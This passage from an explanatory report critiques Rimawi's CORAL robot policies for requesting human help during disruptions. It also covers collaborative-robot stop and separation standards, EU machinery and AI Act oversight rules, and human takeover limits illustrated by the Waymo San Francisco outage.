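The factor β is 2 if the players choose the same action and 1 if they do not. The software looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. If there are several, it picks the one with the highest combined payoff. Rimawi also describes a fallback in which the players choose at random, with calculated probabilities, if no such pair exists. But with two actions and these payoffs, at least one always exists, so the fallback should never be needed.

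With the earlier numbers, the game always results in asking, however confident the classifier is. If both players choose to sort alone, the greenness player gets 0.616 × (1 − p). It would get 0.648 × (1 − p) by switching to asking, even without the bonus for agreement, so sorting alone is not an equilibrium.

Now suppose the emissions are 3 units and 2 units instead of 2 and 1. Both agreements become equilibria, and the robot should ask only when its confidence is below 0.331. Confidence can't be that low with three classes, so a modest change in one estimate has taken the robot from always asking to never asking. Rimawi does not list the attribute values for each object, so it is unclear how often this happened in the experiments. Such jumps are undesirable when the estimates change after every action.

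Human help also has opposite effects in the two formulas. In the weighted sum, the score rises with the number of interactions left, so using human help lowers it. The game uses 1/h, which is larger when fewer interactions are left, so using help counts as a benefit. Rimawi describes the greenness player as reducing emissions by relying more on people, but elsewhere counts dependence on people as a failure of greenness.

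The history of the formulas suggests a mistake. In the 2023 version by Rimawi and colleagues, h was the number of interactions an action *needs*. With that definition, the weighted sum favoured human help and the game penalised it. *CAIS-DMA* changed h to the number of interactions *remaining* but still inverted it only in the game, so the weighted sum now penalises human help and the game favours it. Comparing the two policies therefore partly means comparing opposite views of whether human help is good.

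### A policy that learns during the disruption

The third policy uses Q-learning, a method that estimates by trial and error how much reward each action will eventually bring. The software keeps a table with a value for every combination of state and action. After each action, it updates the entry:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward + discount × best value in the next state − old value)

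The discount determines how much later rewards count, so Q-learning, unlike the weighted sum, can account for the future benefit of a training example. The software usually picks the action with the highest value in the table, but occasionally it picks one at random to see whether it is better.

In CORAL, the state is a weighted sum of the running times and emissions of recent actions. The list of recent actions resets each time the robot sorts an object alone. The reward is the product of the classifier's confidences over those actions, divided by the number of actions, so it favours sorting an object alone early.

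The reward does not include emissions or human interactions. Emissions are part of the state, but Rimawi rounded the state to two decimal places to keep the table small. The recorded emissions are a few hundred-thousandths of a kilogram per object, so if they entered the sum in kilograms, the rounding removed them. In that case, Q-learning had very little to balance and was mostly optimizing for high confidence with few requests for help.

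### Four runs with the lamp off

Rimawi tested CORAL's own rule, which uses only the threshold K, and each of the three policies once on the real robot. The robot first learned to sort with the lamp on. The experimenter then switched the lamp off and, once the ACR had fallen to zero, let the policy under test take over. The policy stopped supporting the robot after the classifier had been confident about five objects in a row. Rimawi kept the object colours, laboratory lighting and belt speed the same in all four runs.

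| Policy | Sorted alone, lamp on | Sorted alone, lamp off | Mean emissions per object, lamp off (kg CO₂e) | Recovered in the dark? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL's own rule | 79% | 53% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ as printed | Yes |
| Weighted sum | 87% | 76% | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | No |
| Game | 84% | 74% | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | Yes |
| Q-learning | 77% | 91% | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ | Yes |

The robot never recovered under the weighted sum. It sorted 76% of objects alone in the dark, slightly more than under the game, but its ACR did not stay above the minimum for long enough. The way the software computes the ACR could explain this, because the policy may have made the robot sort objects that the classifier was still unsure about. The robot continued to fail after the lamp came back on, which Rimawi attributes to its long training on dark images.

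The robot did recover under CORAL's own rule, so in this pair of runs it did better without the weighted sum than with it. But the person had to do more of the work, sorting 47% of the objects in the dark, compared with 24% under the weighted sum and 26% under the game.

The robot recovered fastest with Q-learning and needed the person for only 9% of objects, though it did not settle again after the lamp came back on. Rimawi reports that the ACR entered the recovered state at about the time the Q-learning software started, which makes it harder to credit the learning for the recovery. The table of values starts at zero when the disruption begins, so the software had learned almost nothing when the recovery began. The classifier may have been about to recover anyway, and one run can't rule this out.

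No policy was active yet in the steady states, so they give a rough idea of how much the runs differ by chance. The share of objects that the robot sorted alone ranged from 77% to 87%, which makes a two-point difference between the weighted sum and the game meaningless. The rise from 53% under CORAL's own rule to at least 74% under the three policies is larger than this spread and probably real. But part of the rise follows directly from policies that made the robot sort alone. Also, none of Rimawi's four performance measures counts objects in the wrong box.

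The emissions in the first row are almost certainly a misprint. In the steady state, the other three runs each averaged 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ kg per object, but the run with CORAL's own rule averaged 2.1 × 10⁻⁴, the same digits but ten times as much. Rimawi doesn't explain the difference. He also writes that CORAL's own rule had the lowest emissions in simulation and that this matched the real runs, which is true only if the exponent should be −5. In the abstract he posted in November 2025, he likewise describes the extra emissions as marginal, although the printed numbers would make them a large reduction.

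If the exponent is −5, CORAL's own rule emitted 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ kg per object in the dark, the game emitted about 40% more, and Q-learning emitted 2.7 times as much as CORAL's rule. Rimawi attributes the increase under Q-learning to the computing needed to monitor the robot's surroundings and keep learning.

The run with CORAL's own rule seems to be the one that Rimawi and Todescato published in 2024, since both cover 208 objects. But in the 2024 paper, the person sorted 44 of 82 objects in the dark, or 54%, whereas the thesis gives 47%. The threshold also differs, at 0.40 in the paper and about 0.38 in the thesis. A lower threshold would reduce the number of requests, but Rimawi does not say whether this explains the different percentages.

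### Eight hundred simulated runs

To repeat the comparison more often, Rimawi replaced the cameras with stored photographs of CORAL's objects and ran each policy 100 times for each of two disruptions. The first was a filter that darkened the images to imitate the failed lamp. The second simulated an attacker tampering with images on their way to the classifier. It used histogram equalisation, which spreads the brightness values in a picture more evenly and so changes the features the classifier relies on.

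The table shows the average length of the disruptive state, counted in objects.

| Policy | Darkness | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 115 | 62 |
| Game | 118 | 63 |
| Weighted sum | 122 | 65 |
| CORAL's own rule | 138 | 65 |

In darkness, Q-learning shortened the disruptive state by 23 objects, or 17%, compared with CORAL's own rule. In a separate two-hour test, the real robot handled 266 objects. At that pace, 23 objects would take about ten minutes. Shortening a disruption by that much would be useful on a production line, provided the robot sorted the objects correctly.

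The differences between the three policies are much smaller. Q-learning beat the game-based policy by three objects in darkness and by one with altered images. With altered images, the weighted sum did no better than CORAL's own rule. Rimawi reports averages but not how much the hundred runs varied, so it is hard to know whether gaps of this size reflect real differences.

The simulations also cast doubt on the most dramatic result from the real robot, the weighted sum's failure to recover. In simulated darkness, the weighted sum took only four objects longer to recover than the game. Either its failure in the laboratory was partly bad luck, or the simulation leaves out something that made the real task harder. The missing factor could be labelling errors, since the simulated person always gives the correct label, whereas a real person can make mistakes and the cameras can misread the person's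 movement.

Under both disruptions, the robot sorted the largest share of objects without help when it used Q-learning, followed by the weighted sum, the game and CORAL's own rule. Emissions were highest under Q-learning and lowest under CORAL's own rule in both cases. These results support Rimawi's broad claim that the policies reduce requests for help but require more computing, at least for this classifier and these images.

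However, counting recovery in objects can hide how long it takes. If the person takes twice as long as the arm, a recovery with many requests for help lasts longer than one with the same object count and fewer requests. Rimawi also measures recovery speed by the share of the disruptive state spent recovering. Leaving the lamp off for longer after the robot has recovered lowers this share and makes the recovery look faster. The time until correct sorting resumes would be more useful to a factory.

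### How much energy was at stake?

The emissions in these comparisons cover only the classifier's computing, not the motors, the conveyor belt or the rest of the electronics. In a 2022 proposal, Rimawi had argued for asking the person partly because the arm's wrong moves waste energy, but the later emissions measure leaves out that waste.

During the two-hour test, Rimawi connected the whole system to a power meter, which recorded 0.6 kilowatt-hours. That is equivalent to 0.198 kg of carbon dioxide, or about 0.74 grams per object. With the exponent corrected, Q-learning produced about 0.02 grams more per object than CORAL's own rule, or 3% of the total.

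Rimawi then used containers, which package each program with everything it needs to run, to move the software from three computers to one. Energy use fell to 0.3 kilowatt-hours, and the robot handled slightly more objects. The saving is approximate because the meter showed only one decimal place, and the test can't separate the effect of the containers from that of using fewer computers. Still, the change saved about 0.38 grams per object, roughly 17 times the difference between Q-learning and CORAL's own rule.

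Emissions from the classifier are therefore a weak reason to choose one policy over another on this robot. The person's time probably matters much more, but the policies only count interactions, not how long each one takes, how tiring it is or what other work it interrupts. In 2023, Rimawi and colleagues left human energy and financial cost to future work, and neither is among the attributes in the 2025 thesis.

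### What the robot could not choose

All the experiments used one robot in one laboratory, sorting objects by three colours with a simple linear model. In Rimawi and Todescato's run, the objects arrived in a fixed order of red, green and blue. Rimawi describes the policies as mainly exploratory and claims only that they generalise to similar collaborative robots in other laboratories. That limit seems right, because a robot that handles unfamiliar objects or uses a much larger model could have quite different costs for asking and learning.

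CORAL's policies also had a narrow set of actions. The robot could sort alone, which is normal operation, or ask the person, which hands over a single decision. It could not pause or keep working at a lower speed. Rimawi's 2022 proposal did include a form of degraded mode. When the classifier was unsure, the conveyor would slow down so that the camera could take a second picture before the object left the arm's reach. If that picture did not help, the robot would leave the object to the person without moving the arm. Slowing down would have been a poor response to the failed lamp, because the second picture would be dark too, but it might have helped with an object that was badly placed or briefly in shadow. By 2023, the set of actions no longer included this option.

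The operator followed ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for the safety of collaborative robots, but the experiments did not measure injury, contact or the distance between the person and the arm. The robot could therefore gain speed by moving more often beside a person while its camera was unreliable, with no penalty in its score. *CAIS-DMA* proposed a future experiment in which an attack changes the safe distance between the person and the arm, to study how to trade safety against performance. If safety were just another term in the weighted sum, a large enough saving in time could justify a smaller distance, unless a minimum distance were fixed.

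## What does it cost to slow or stop a robot, and when is stopping unsafe?

Robot safety standards set minimum distances of this kind, so a robot near a person sometimes has to slow down or stop, no matter how much time continuing would save. The main standard for factory robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including the gripper, the parts and the task.

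### Ways to slow down or stop

| Response | What the robot does | Power to the motors |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced speed | Keeps working at no more than 250 millimetres a second | On |
| Power and force limiting | Keeps working and may touch a person, within limits on pressure and force | On |
| Monitored standstill | Holds still while a safety function checks that it does not move | On |
| Protective stop | Halts because a safeguard, such as a laser scanner, has detected a person | On or off afterwards |
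| Emergency stop | Halts because somebody has pressed the button | Off afterwards |

Engineers sort stops into three categories by whether and when the motors lose power. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. Each joint then brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm brakes under power, stays on its path, and loses power once it is still. A category 2 stop also brakes the arm under power but leaves the power on afterward, so the robot can resume quickly. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1.

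By default, a protective stop must also be more dependable than an emergency stop. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists the default targets in Part 2 as performance level d for a protective stop, meaning less than one dangerous failure per million hours, and level c for an emergency stop, meaning less than three. An emergency stop can have the lower target because it is a backup that works only if somebody notices the danger and reaches the button.

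ISO/TS 15066, the specification that CORAL's operator followed, was published as a separate document in 2016. The 2025 revision moved most of that document into Part 2, which now covers three ways of sharing a workspace: a person guides the arm by hand, the robot limits its force, or the robot adjusts its speed to its distance from the person. The formula for that distance is in a mandatory annex, but the annex with the contact limits is only informative.

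ISO (2025) no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because only a complete application can be shown to be safe for collaboration. The same arm poses different risks when carrying a box of paper tissues than a hot metal bolt.

Both parts also have requirements for restarting. A restart interlock keeps the robot still after a stop until somebody deliberately resets it, so it doesn't start moving while a person is reaching into the cell. The revision also adds a safety function for a normal stop, such as at the end of a shift, which IBF Solutions says should discourage workers from using the emergency stop routinely. According to *Warning! Explicit Content* (Nelson Shea, 2025), Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from just a few in the 2011 edition.

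### How far away must the robot stop?

Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot must be able to stop before a person reaches it. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_p is the protective separation distance, the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop in time.
- S_h is how far the person moves while the robot reacts and brakes.
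- S_r is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake.
- S_s is how far the robot moves while braking.
- C is how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d and Z_r are the uncertainties in the positions of the person and the robot.

*LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* replaces the first three terms with speeds and times. If v_h is the person's speed, v_r the robot's speed, t_r the reaction time and t_s the braking time, then

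S_p = (v_h + v_r) × t_r + (v_h + v_r/2) × t_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The robot's speed is halved in the second term because a robot that brakes steadily moves at half its initial speed on average.

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second, the speed that safety engineers normally assume. Suppose also that braking slows the robot by 4 metres a second every second, and that C and the uncertainties add up to 0.2 metres.

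| Robot speed (m/s) | Reaction time (s) | Person moves (m) | Robot moves before braking (m) | Robot brakes (m) | Margins (m) | Separation needed (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 2.03 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.12 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 2.22 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 3.30 |

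When the robot moves at 1 metre a second, an extra 0.3 seconds of delay adds 0.78 metres to the separation needed, because the person and the robot approach each other at a combined 2.6 metres a second. Doubling the robot's speed adds even more, because it quadruples the braking distance and doubles the braking time, during which the person keeps walking.

Under the formula, slowing the robot can reduce the required separation only to 0.52 metres, because a person could still walk into a barely moving robot during the reaction time. Tasks that need closer contact, such as passing a part from gripper to hand, have to rely on limiting the robot's force instead.

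*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* points out that the reaction time must include the longest time the safety software could take. If a neural network usually finds the person in 0.05 seconds but occasionally takes 0.35, the engineer has to use 0.35. This applies only to software that the safety function depends on. A slow colour classifier like CORAL's would delay the sorting but would not increase the separation distance if a separate scanner detects people.

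### The cost of working slowly

Murali, Darvish and Mastrogiovanni (2020), in *Deployment and Evaluation of a Flexible Human-Robot Collaboration Model*, measured how much of a drawback a speed limit can be. They tested a robot arm with ten employees at a factory run by Schaeffler, a maker of wheel bearings. Each employee inspected 15 parts, and either the employee or the robot packed each one on a pallet. The planning software used an AND/OR graph, a diagram of the alternative ways to complete a task, so the person could take over a part from the robot and the robot could carry on with the next one.

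An employee working alone filled the pallet in an average of 3.15 minutes. With the robot, successful runs averaged 8.03 minutes. Six of the 30 experiments failed, mostly because the vision system misjudged how to grip a part. Murali and colleagues attribute much of the delay to the speed limit of 250 millimetres a second. The robot was active for 402 of the 482 seconds in an average successful run.

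The robot would have to finish its share in about 109 seconds to match the employee working alone. It would need to move at least 0.92 metres a second, 3.7 times the limit, even if it also gripped and released faster. In the worked example above, that speed requires a separation of about 1.2 metres, which is hard to maintain when the employee keeps placing parts within the robot's reach.

The robot did save the employees work. They were busy for at most 78 seconds per pallet, compared with 189 seconds when they worked alone, and no longer had to lift parts of up to 5.5 kilograms onto the pallet. But a worker who has to wait beside the robot gains little from the saved time. The trials were short and filmed, so they also couldn't measure how much an employee would slow down over an eight-hour shift of packing by hand.

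### The cost of stopping often

Slowing down can still be worthwhile if it prevents enough stops. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) studied this trade-off in two working factory cells. In each cell, a laser scanner detects people in two areas. The robot stops when someone is in the protective field. In the warning field around it, the robot slows down as the person gets closer.

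A large protective field allows a fast robot but also catches people who are only walking past. A small one causes fewer stops but requires a slower robot or harder braking. Bajrami and colleagues recorded where people went over several shifts, replayed their movements against each possible field, and chose the one with the lowest cost:

cost = c_s × stop rate + c_p × (1 − v/v_nom)

Here c_s is the time lost per stop, including the restart, c_p is the penalty for running below normal speed, v is the speed the field allows, and v_nom is the normal speed. Like Sandia's resilience cost, this is a weighted sum, but both terms are in the same unit, lost production time.

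In one of the cells, this method reduced the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells. This is some of the best recent evidence because it comes from real production. However, Bajrami and colleagues do not report how many stops the change prevented, how long each stop lasted or what else might have changed during the test.

The worked example can be used to estimate how many stops a smaller field would need to prevent. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, the two distances allow speeds of 1.54 and 1.22 metres a second. If the robot spent 30 minutes of every hour moving at the higher speed, the same movements would take 38 minutes at the lower one. If each stop loses 20 seconds, the smaller field is worthwhile only if it prevents about 24 stops in that time, which is plausible beside a busy walkway but unlikely in a quiet corner.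 The formula's speed penalty gives a lower break-even point of 19 stops because it uses the 21% cut in speed rather than the resulting 27% increase in movement time.

Other researchers have tried to avoid stops by continuously recalculating the safety zone. Bajrami and colleagues cite a controller by Scalera and colleagues that shortened total task time by up to 60.8% compared with a fixed zone and by up to 26.5% compared with another adjustable zone. Those tests assumed the robot always had the person's location, so gains would probably be smaller in a factory with blocked views and passing workers.

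Standard speed and separation monitoring also assumes that a person keeps moving at a constant speed, which can cause unnecessary stops. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) included the person's acceleration when predicting their movement and tested two versions on a real arm. The version that mainly adjusted the robot's speed strayed 63% less from the planned path than the other. Staying on the path matters for tasks such as gluing or welding, where swerving around a person avoids a stop but can spoil the part.

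### Restarting, and changing the rules

How much time and work a stop takes depends heavily on how the robot restarts. Under speed and separation monitoring, a robot that stopped because a person came too close may resume within seconds of the person leaving. After an emergency stop, somebody has to find the cause, check that the cell is empty, reset the system and often move the arm back to a known starting position (re-homing). The manual for one of Omron's robot arms requires a reboot after a category 0 stop.

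Suppose a cell is meant to make 6 parts a minute. A 3-second stop loses 0.3 parts, and a five-minute reboot loses 30, as many as a hundred 3-second stops. A stop can also ruin the part in progress, for example if glue sets before the robot finishes applying it. The number of stops is therefore a poor measure of the loss they cause, and a robot that can choose between a controlled stop now and a possible fault later should take into account the restart each would require.

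Changing the settings to avoid stops is also expensive, since any change to an approved safety system requires a new risk assessment. Bajrami and colleagues could not find test customers beyond the two companies, and both were reluctant to modify cells that had already passed acceptance tests. They cite a survey of German robot integrators in which only 32% thought it worthwhile to reassess a working cell using new data.

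### What an interruption costs the person

A robot that pauses to ask a question also interrupts whatever the person is doing. In *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (Mannem, Macke and colleagues, 2023), 30 students memorised ten words while walking to a workstation. In 15 of the 16 trials, a robot controlled by a hidden operator asked where they were going so that it could bring the right pen.

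The robot's questions barely affected the students' memory. They recalled about 75% of the words with or without the questions, and only one of 27 comparisons showed a significant difference. But they rated the robot as less helpful when it asked questions, usually by less than one point on a five-point scale. They found it more distracting when it asked an open question or spoke from five metres away.

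Each exchange lasted only about five seconds, and the trial without questions always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison. The experiment suggests that brief questions are a small burden during an easy task, but it provides little evidence about interruptions that require a worker to put down a tool, walk to the robot and work out why it stopped.

### When a stop creates a hazard

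The costs described so far are mostly lost time and annoyance, but a badly chosen stop can also injure someone. If a robot arm is pressing a worker's hand against a table when the power goes off and the brakes lock, the arm stays there and keeps pressing. The standard distinguishes this kind of contact, in which the person cannot get away, from a brief push against a person's arm or shoulder that is free to move. Both parts of ISO 10218 also cover moving the robot without drive power, so that people can free someone who is trapped. But releasing a brake can let the robot arm sink under its own weight, possibly onto the trapped person.

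A suction gripper may drop its part when the pump loses power, so a robot that stops with a heavy part above a person's feet needs to keep its grip. IBF Solutions says that a normal stop should not release the load unintentionally.

Some processes are dangerous to interrupt. If a robot stops while pouring molten metal, the metal may keep flowing. If it stops while lifting a part out of an acid bath, the acid may keep corroding the part or drip onto the floor. ISO excludes the hazards of handling molten metals and acids from Part 2, so compliance with the standard doesn't show that such a robot can safely stop halfway. The designer has to find a safe point to stop, such as the end of the pour, and make sure the robot can reach it after a fault.

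These cases show that stopping a robot has drawbacks and is not always possible. A robotaxi that stalls in traffic is an example outside the factory. But they don't justify letting a robot continue whenever stopping is awkward. In the case of the trapped hand, the robot arm should back away slowly or go limp rather than continue or lock in place, provided its designers have made sure it can do so safely.

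### Robots that fall when they lose power

An arm bolted to a table stays upright without power, but a two-legged robot usually falls because it balances by constantly adjusting its joints. A category 0 stop can therefore make it fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. A category 1 stop only delays the fall unless the robot reaches a stable position before losing power.

*Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes Agility Robotics' Digit 5, a humanoid robot for warehouses and factories that can move out of a person's way, stand still or sit down. Sitting reduces the danger of a later fall, but it takes time and power. If it took two seconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres a second would cover 3.2 metres before the robot was seated. The robot would therefore need to detect people from much further away than a robot arm does. It would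 also need reserve power and perhaps a simpler backup controller in case the main one fails.

Existing standards leave a gap for mobile robots that have to balance. ISO 10218 does not cover the hazards of robots that move around, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that have to balance. ISO is therefore developing ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots, legged or wheeled, that could become unstable without power. In mid-2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation (stage 30.20), so manufacturers cannot yet certify a robot to a finished version. A second part will cover how companies install and use these robots. According to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put completion at about mid-2028.

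China's national standards for humanoid robots take effect on 1 April 2027. They recommend a maximum speed of 0.5 metres a second near people, according to *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), an article in the Beijing newspaper 北京日报. A speed limit reduces the force of a collision and the braking distance, but it does not prevent a robot from falling over.

### What European law requires

Following ISO 10218 is voluntary in the European Union. On 7 September 2026, the European Commission listed the 2025 edition under the Machinery Directive, the EU's current safety law for machines. Authorities therefore presume that a robot built to that edition meets the parts of the Directive that the standard covers.

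Regulation 2023/1230 replaces the Directive on 20 January 2027. An emergency stop must still halt a dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating new risks. Cutting power to a robot that would then fall on someone seems to conflict with that requirement. The law also allows stops that leave the power on for operational reasons, if the machine monitors and maintains the stop.

The Regulation adds requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", such as those that keep learning in use. The manufacturer's risk assessment must consider how that behaviour could foreseeably change after sale. The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. If software makes safety decisions, the manufacturer must also enable data about those decisions to be recorded and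 kept for a year. BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-1* (2025) includes a table that matches its clauses to the old Directive, not to these new requirements.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to intervene or press a stop button that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". For a balancing robot, that could mean sitting down before the power goes off. As adopted in 2024, the Act would apply these duties to AI in products such as machinery from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying this to as late as 2 August 2028. Manufacturers need to check the amended text for the date and any change in how it treats machinery.

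Under the 2024 text, the duties apply only if the AI is a safety component of a product, or the product itself, and that product needs an independent safety assessment. The Machinery Regulation requires such an assessment for self-evolving systems that use machine learning to perform safety functions. A model like CORAL's, which sorts objects while a separate system protects the person, would probably fall outside both rules. Its manufacturer would still have to make sure people can correct the robot, for example by keeping an earlier version of the model that a technician can restore.

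## Can people take over when the robot hands back control?

The law can require that people be able to correct a robot, but whether they manage it depends on who is there and what they can see and do. When the lamp over the sorting line fails, the operator beside the belt can sort by hand. Taking over is harder if the operator is busy, the supervisor is in another city, or many robots need help at once.

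### What a handover needs

| Condition | On the sorting line | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A free person | The operator has no other urgent work | The operator is clearing a jam on a second machine |
| Information | The operator can see the part and knows why the arm stopped | A remote supervisor sees the same dark image as the model |
| Time to understand | The part stays within reach until the operator decides | The belt carries the part away first |
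| Skill | The operator can tell red from brown in poor light | A new operator has never sorted by hand |
| Authority | The operator may take over at once | The arm stays locked until a manager releases it |

A handover can fail if even one of these is missing. In the warehouse where a robot drove off some stairs after a reset, the operator lacked only information, because people could not read the coded label.

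If each condition held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold at once only 77% of the time. In practice, they often fail together. A plant-wide power cut can increase the model's uncertainty, darken the images a remote supervisor relies on, and send the technician to more urgent repairs elsewhere.

### Harder cases and less practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can undermine the skill people need to take over. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave operators an assortment of others, including the cases the designers found too hard.

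Meanwhile, the operator gets less practice. Manual skills fade without use, and people develop good strategies for controlling a process only by trying them and seeing the results. Watching the machine doesn't replace this practice well, because people cannot stay alert for more than about half an hour when little happens. Bainbridge also noted that operators of industrial plants used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, which someone called in by an alarm cannot do. The last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to act.

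Bainbridge's argument suggests a hidden cost in CORAL's Q-learning policy, which needed the person least: the person practises less and sees mostly doubtful objects.

How much this matters depends on the task. Most people can sort coloured parts without much practice, but running a chemical plant by hand is difficult. The argument also applies less well to remote supervisors, who get plenty of practice from answering robots' questions all day, though mainly ordinary ones. Bainbridge recommended letting operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift or, if that isn't possible, training them on a simulator. A sorting line could provide the manual practice cheaply by switching off the arm for ten minutes a day.

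### How long people take, and what they get wrong

Most measurements of takeover time come from driving. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control when there was no emergency, and they needed between about 2 and 26 seconds. At twelve parts a minute, five parts would go by before the slowest person took over. A robot that allows only for the average takeover time will hand over too late for many people.

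Network delay adds little to the time remote supervisors take to respond. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds between its robotaxis and agents in the United States, and 250 milliseconds for agents abroad. Delays of this size can matter for someone steering remotely, as Tesla's staff may do at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo's agents only advise, and the car can reject their advice. If a car is stopped and waiting for advice, a half-second round trip is trivial compared with the time the agent needs to become free and understand the scene.

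A quick answer can still be wrong. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading children. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash.

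The agent was free and had the authority to answer, so the problem lay in information, time or skill. The car had already taken the safe action and would probably have stayed where it was if nobody had replied. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human judgement was not a dependable check that morning.

We can't calculate an error rate from one wrong answer without knowing how many answers the agents give. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters to seven companies in 2026, reports that all seven refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. The companies also said that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the Austin car did not.

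### The San Francisco outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many of its traffic lights. The electricity company, PG&E, said the main outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city at the time (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025).

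Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to cross and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

The times below come from two filings to California's utilities regulator, Waymo's (2026) and the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026). The second also gives the views of the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

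| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins calling cars back because its own facilities have lost power; emergency dispatchers begin calling its hotline |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car, which delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
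| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers call about a car blocking fire crews on Grant Avenue; one is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports about stopped cars |

After Waymo suspended rides, its cars still had to park or drive to a depot through the same dark intersections, and some of its facilities had no power either. Service resumed the next day.

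Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Some stops resulted from ordinary congestion rather than dark signals. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, later wrote of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure is the number of stops, about two per car. SFCTA also reported that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

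These totals do not show how long the cars blocked traffic. A car that waited three minutes and one that waited thirty each count as one stop that ended well. Waymo declined to give the durations at a city hearing in March 2026.

People outside Waymo bore much of the burden of the recovery. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, lasting two hours and 36 minutes in total, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were also handling 3,978 emergency calls, compared with 2,785 on an average day. A stopped Waymo car delayed one public transport vehicle by 41 minutes. If Waymo calculated its resilience cost only from its own staff time and lost rides, it would leave out the dispatchers' time and the transport delay.

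The outage also exposed a problem with who has authority over a stopped car. Firefighters beside the car can see the street better than anyone at a remote centre. But they first try hand signals, then talk to the company through the car's speaker, and take control themselves only if the company cannot move the car and releases it to them. According to city records, first responders moved at least four cars, while Waymo knew of only two.

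### Was it a failure of the cars?

Early explanations focused on the mobile phone network, and experts told Axios they suspected the cars had lost contact with their remote agents. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving vehicle safety, instead blamed an "operational management failure" in Fortune, in which Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He argued that the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble.

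Waymo's later account of a backlog supports Koopman. The company says the cars had no notable problems in the first hours and requests surged only at about 5 p.m. It then took just under an hour to suspend service. But firefighters had already moved a car at 2:20 p.m., and dispatchers started calling the hotline at about 3 p.m., so anyone in a position to connect these events could have had earlier warning.

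The line between software and management is less clear than Koopman's phrase suggests. During its early deployment, when the fleet was smaller, Waymo had programmed the cars to seek confirmation. Each request may have been sensible for a single car, but the mistake was to keep the rule as the fleet grew without checking what would happen if hundreds of cars applied it on the same afternoon.

### Thirty robots and four supervisors

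Requests that share a cause can overwhelm staff who normally have time to spare. As a simplified example, suppose thirty robots each request help once an hour and each answer takes 2 minutes. Answering them all takes 60 minutes per hour, enough to keep one supervisor busy on average.

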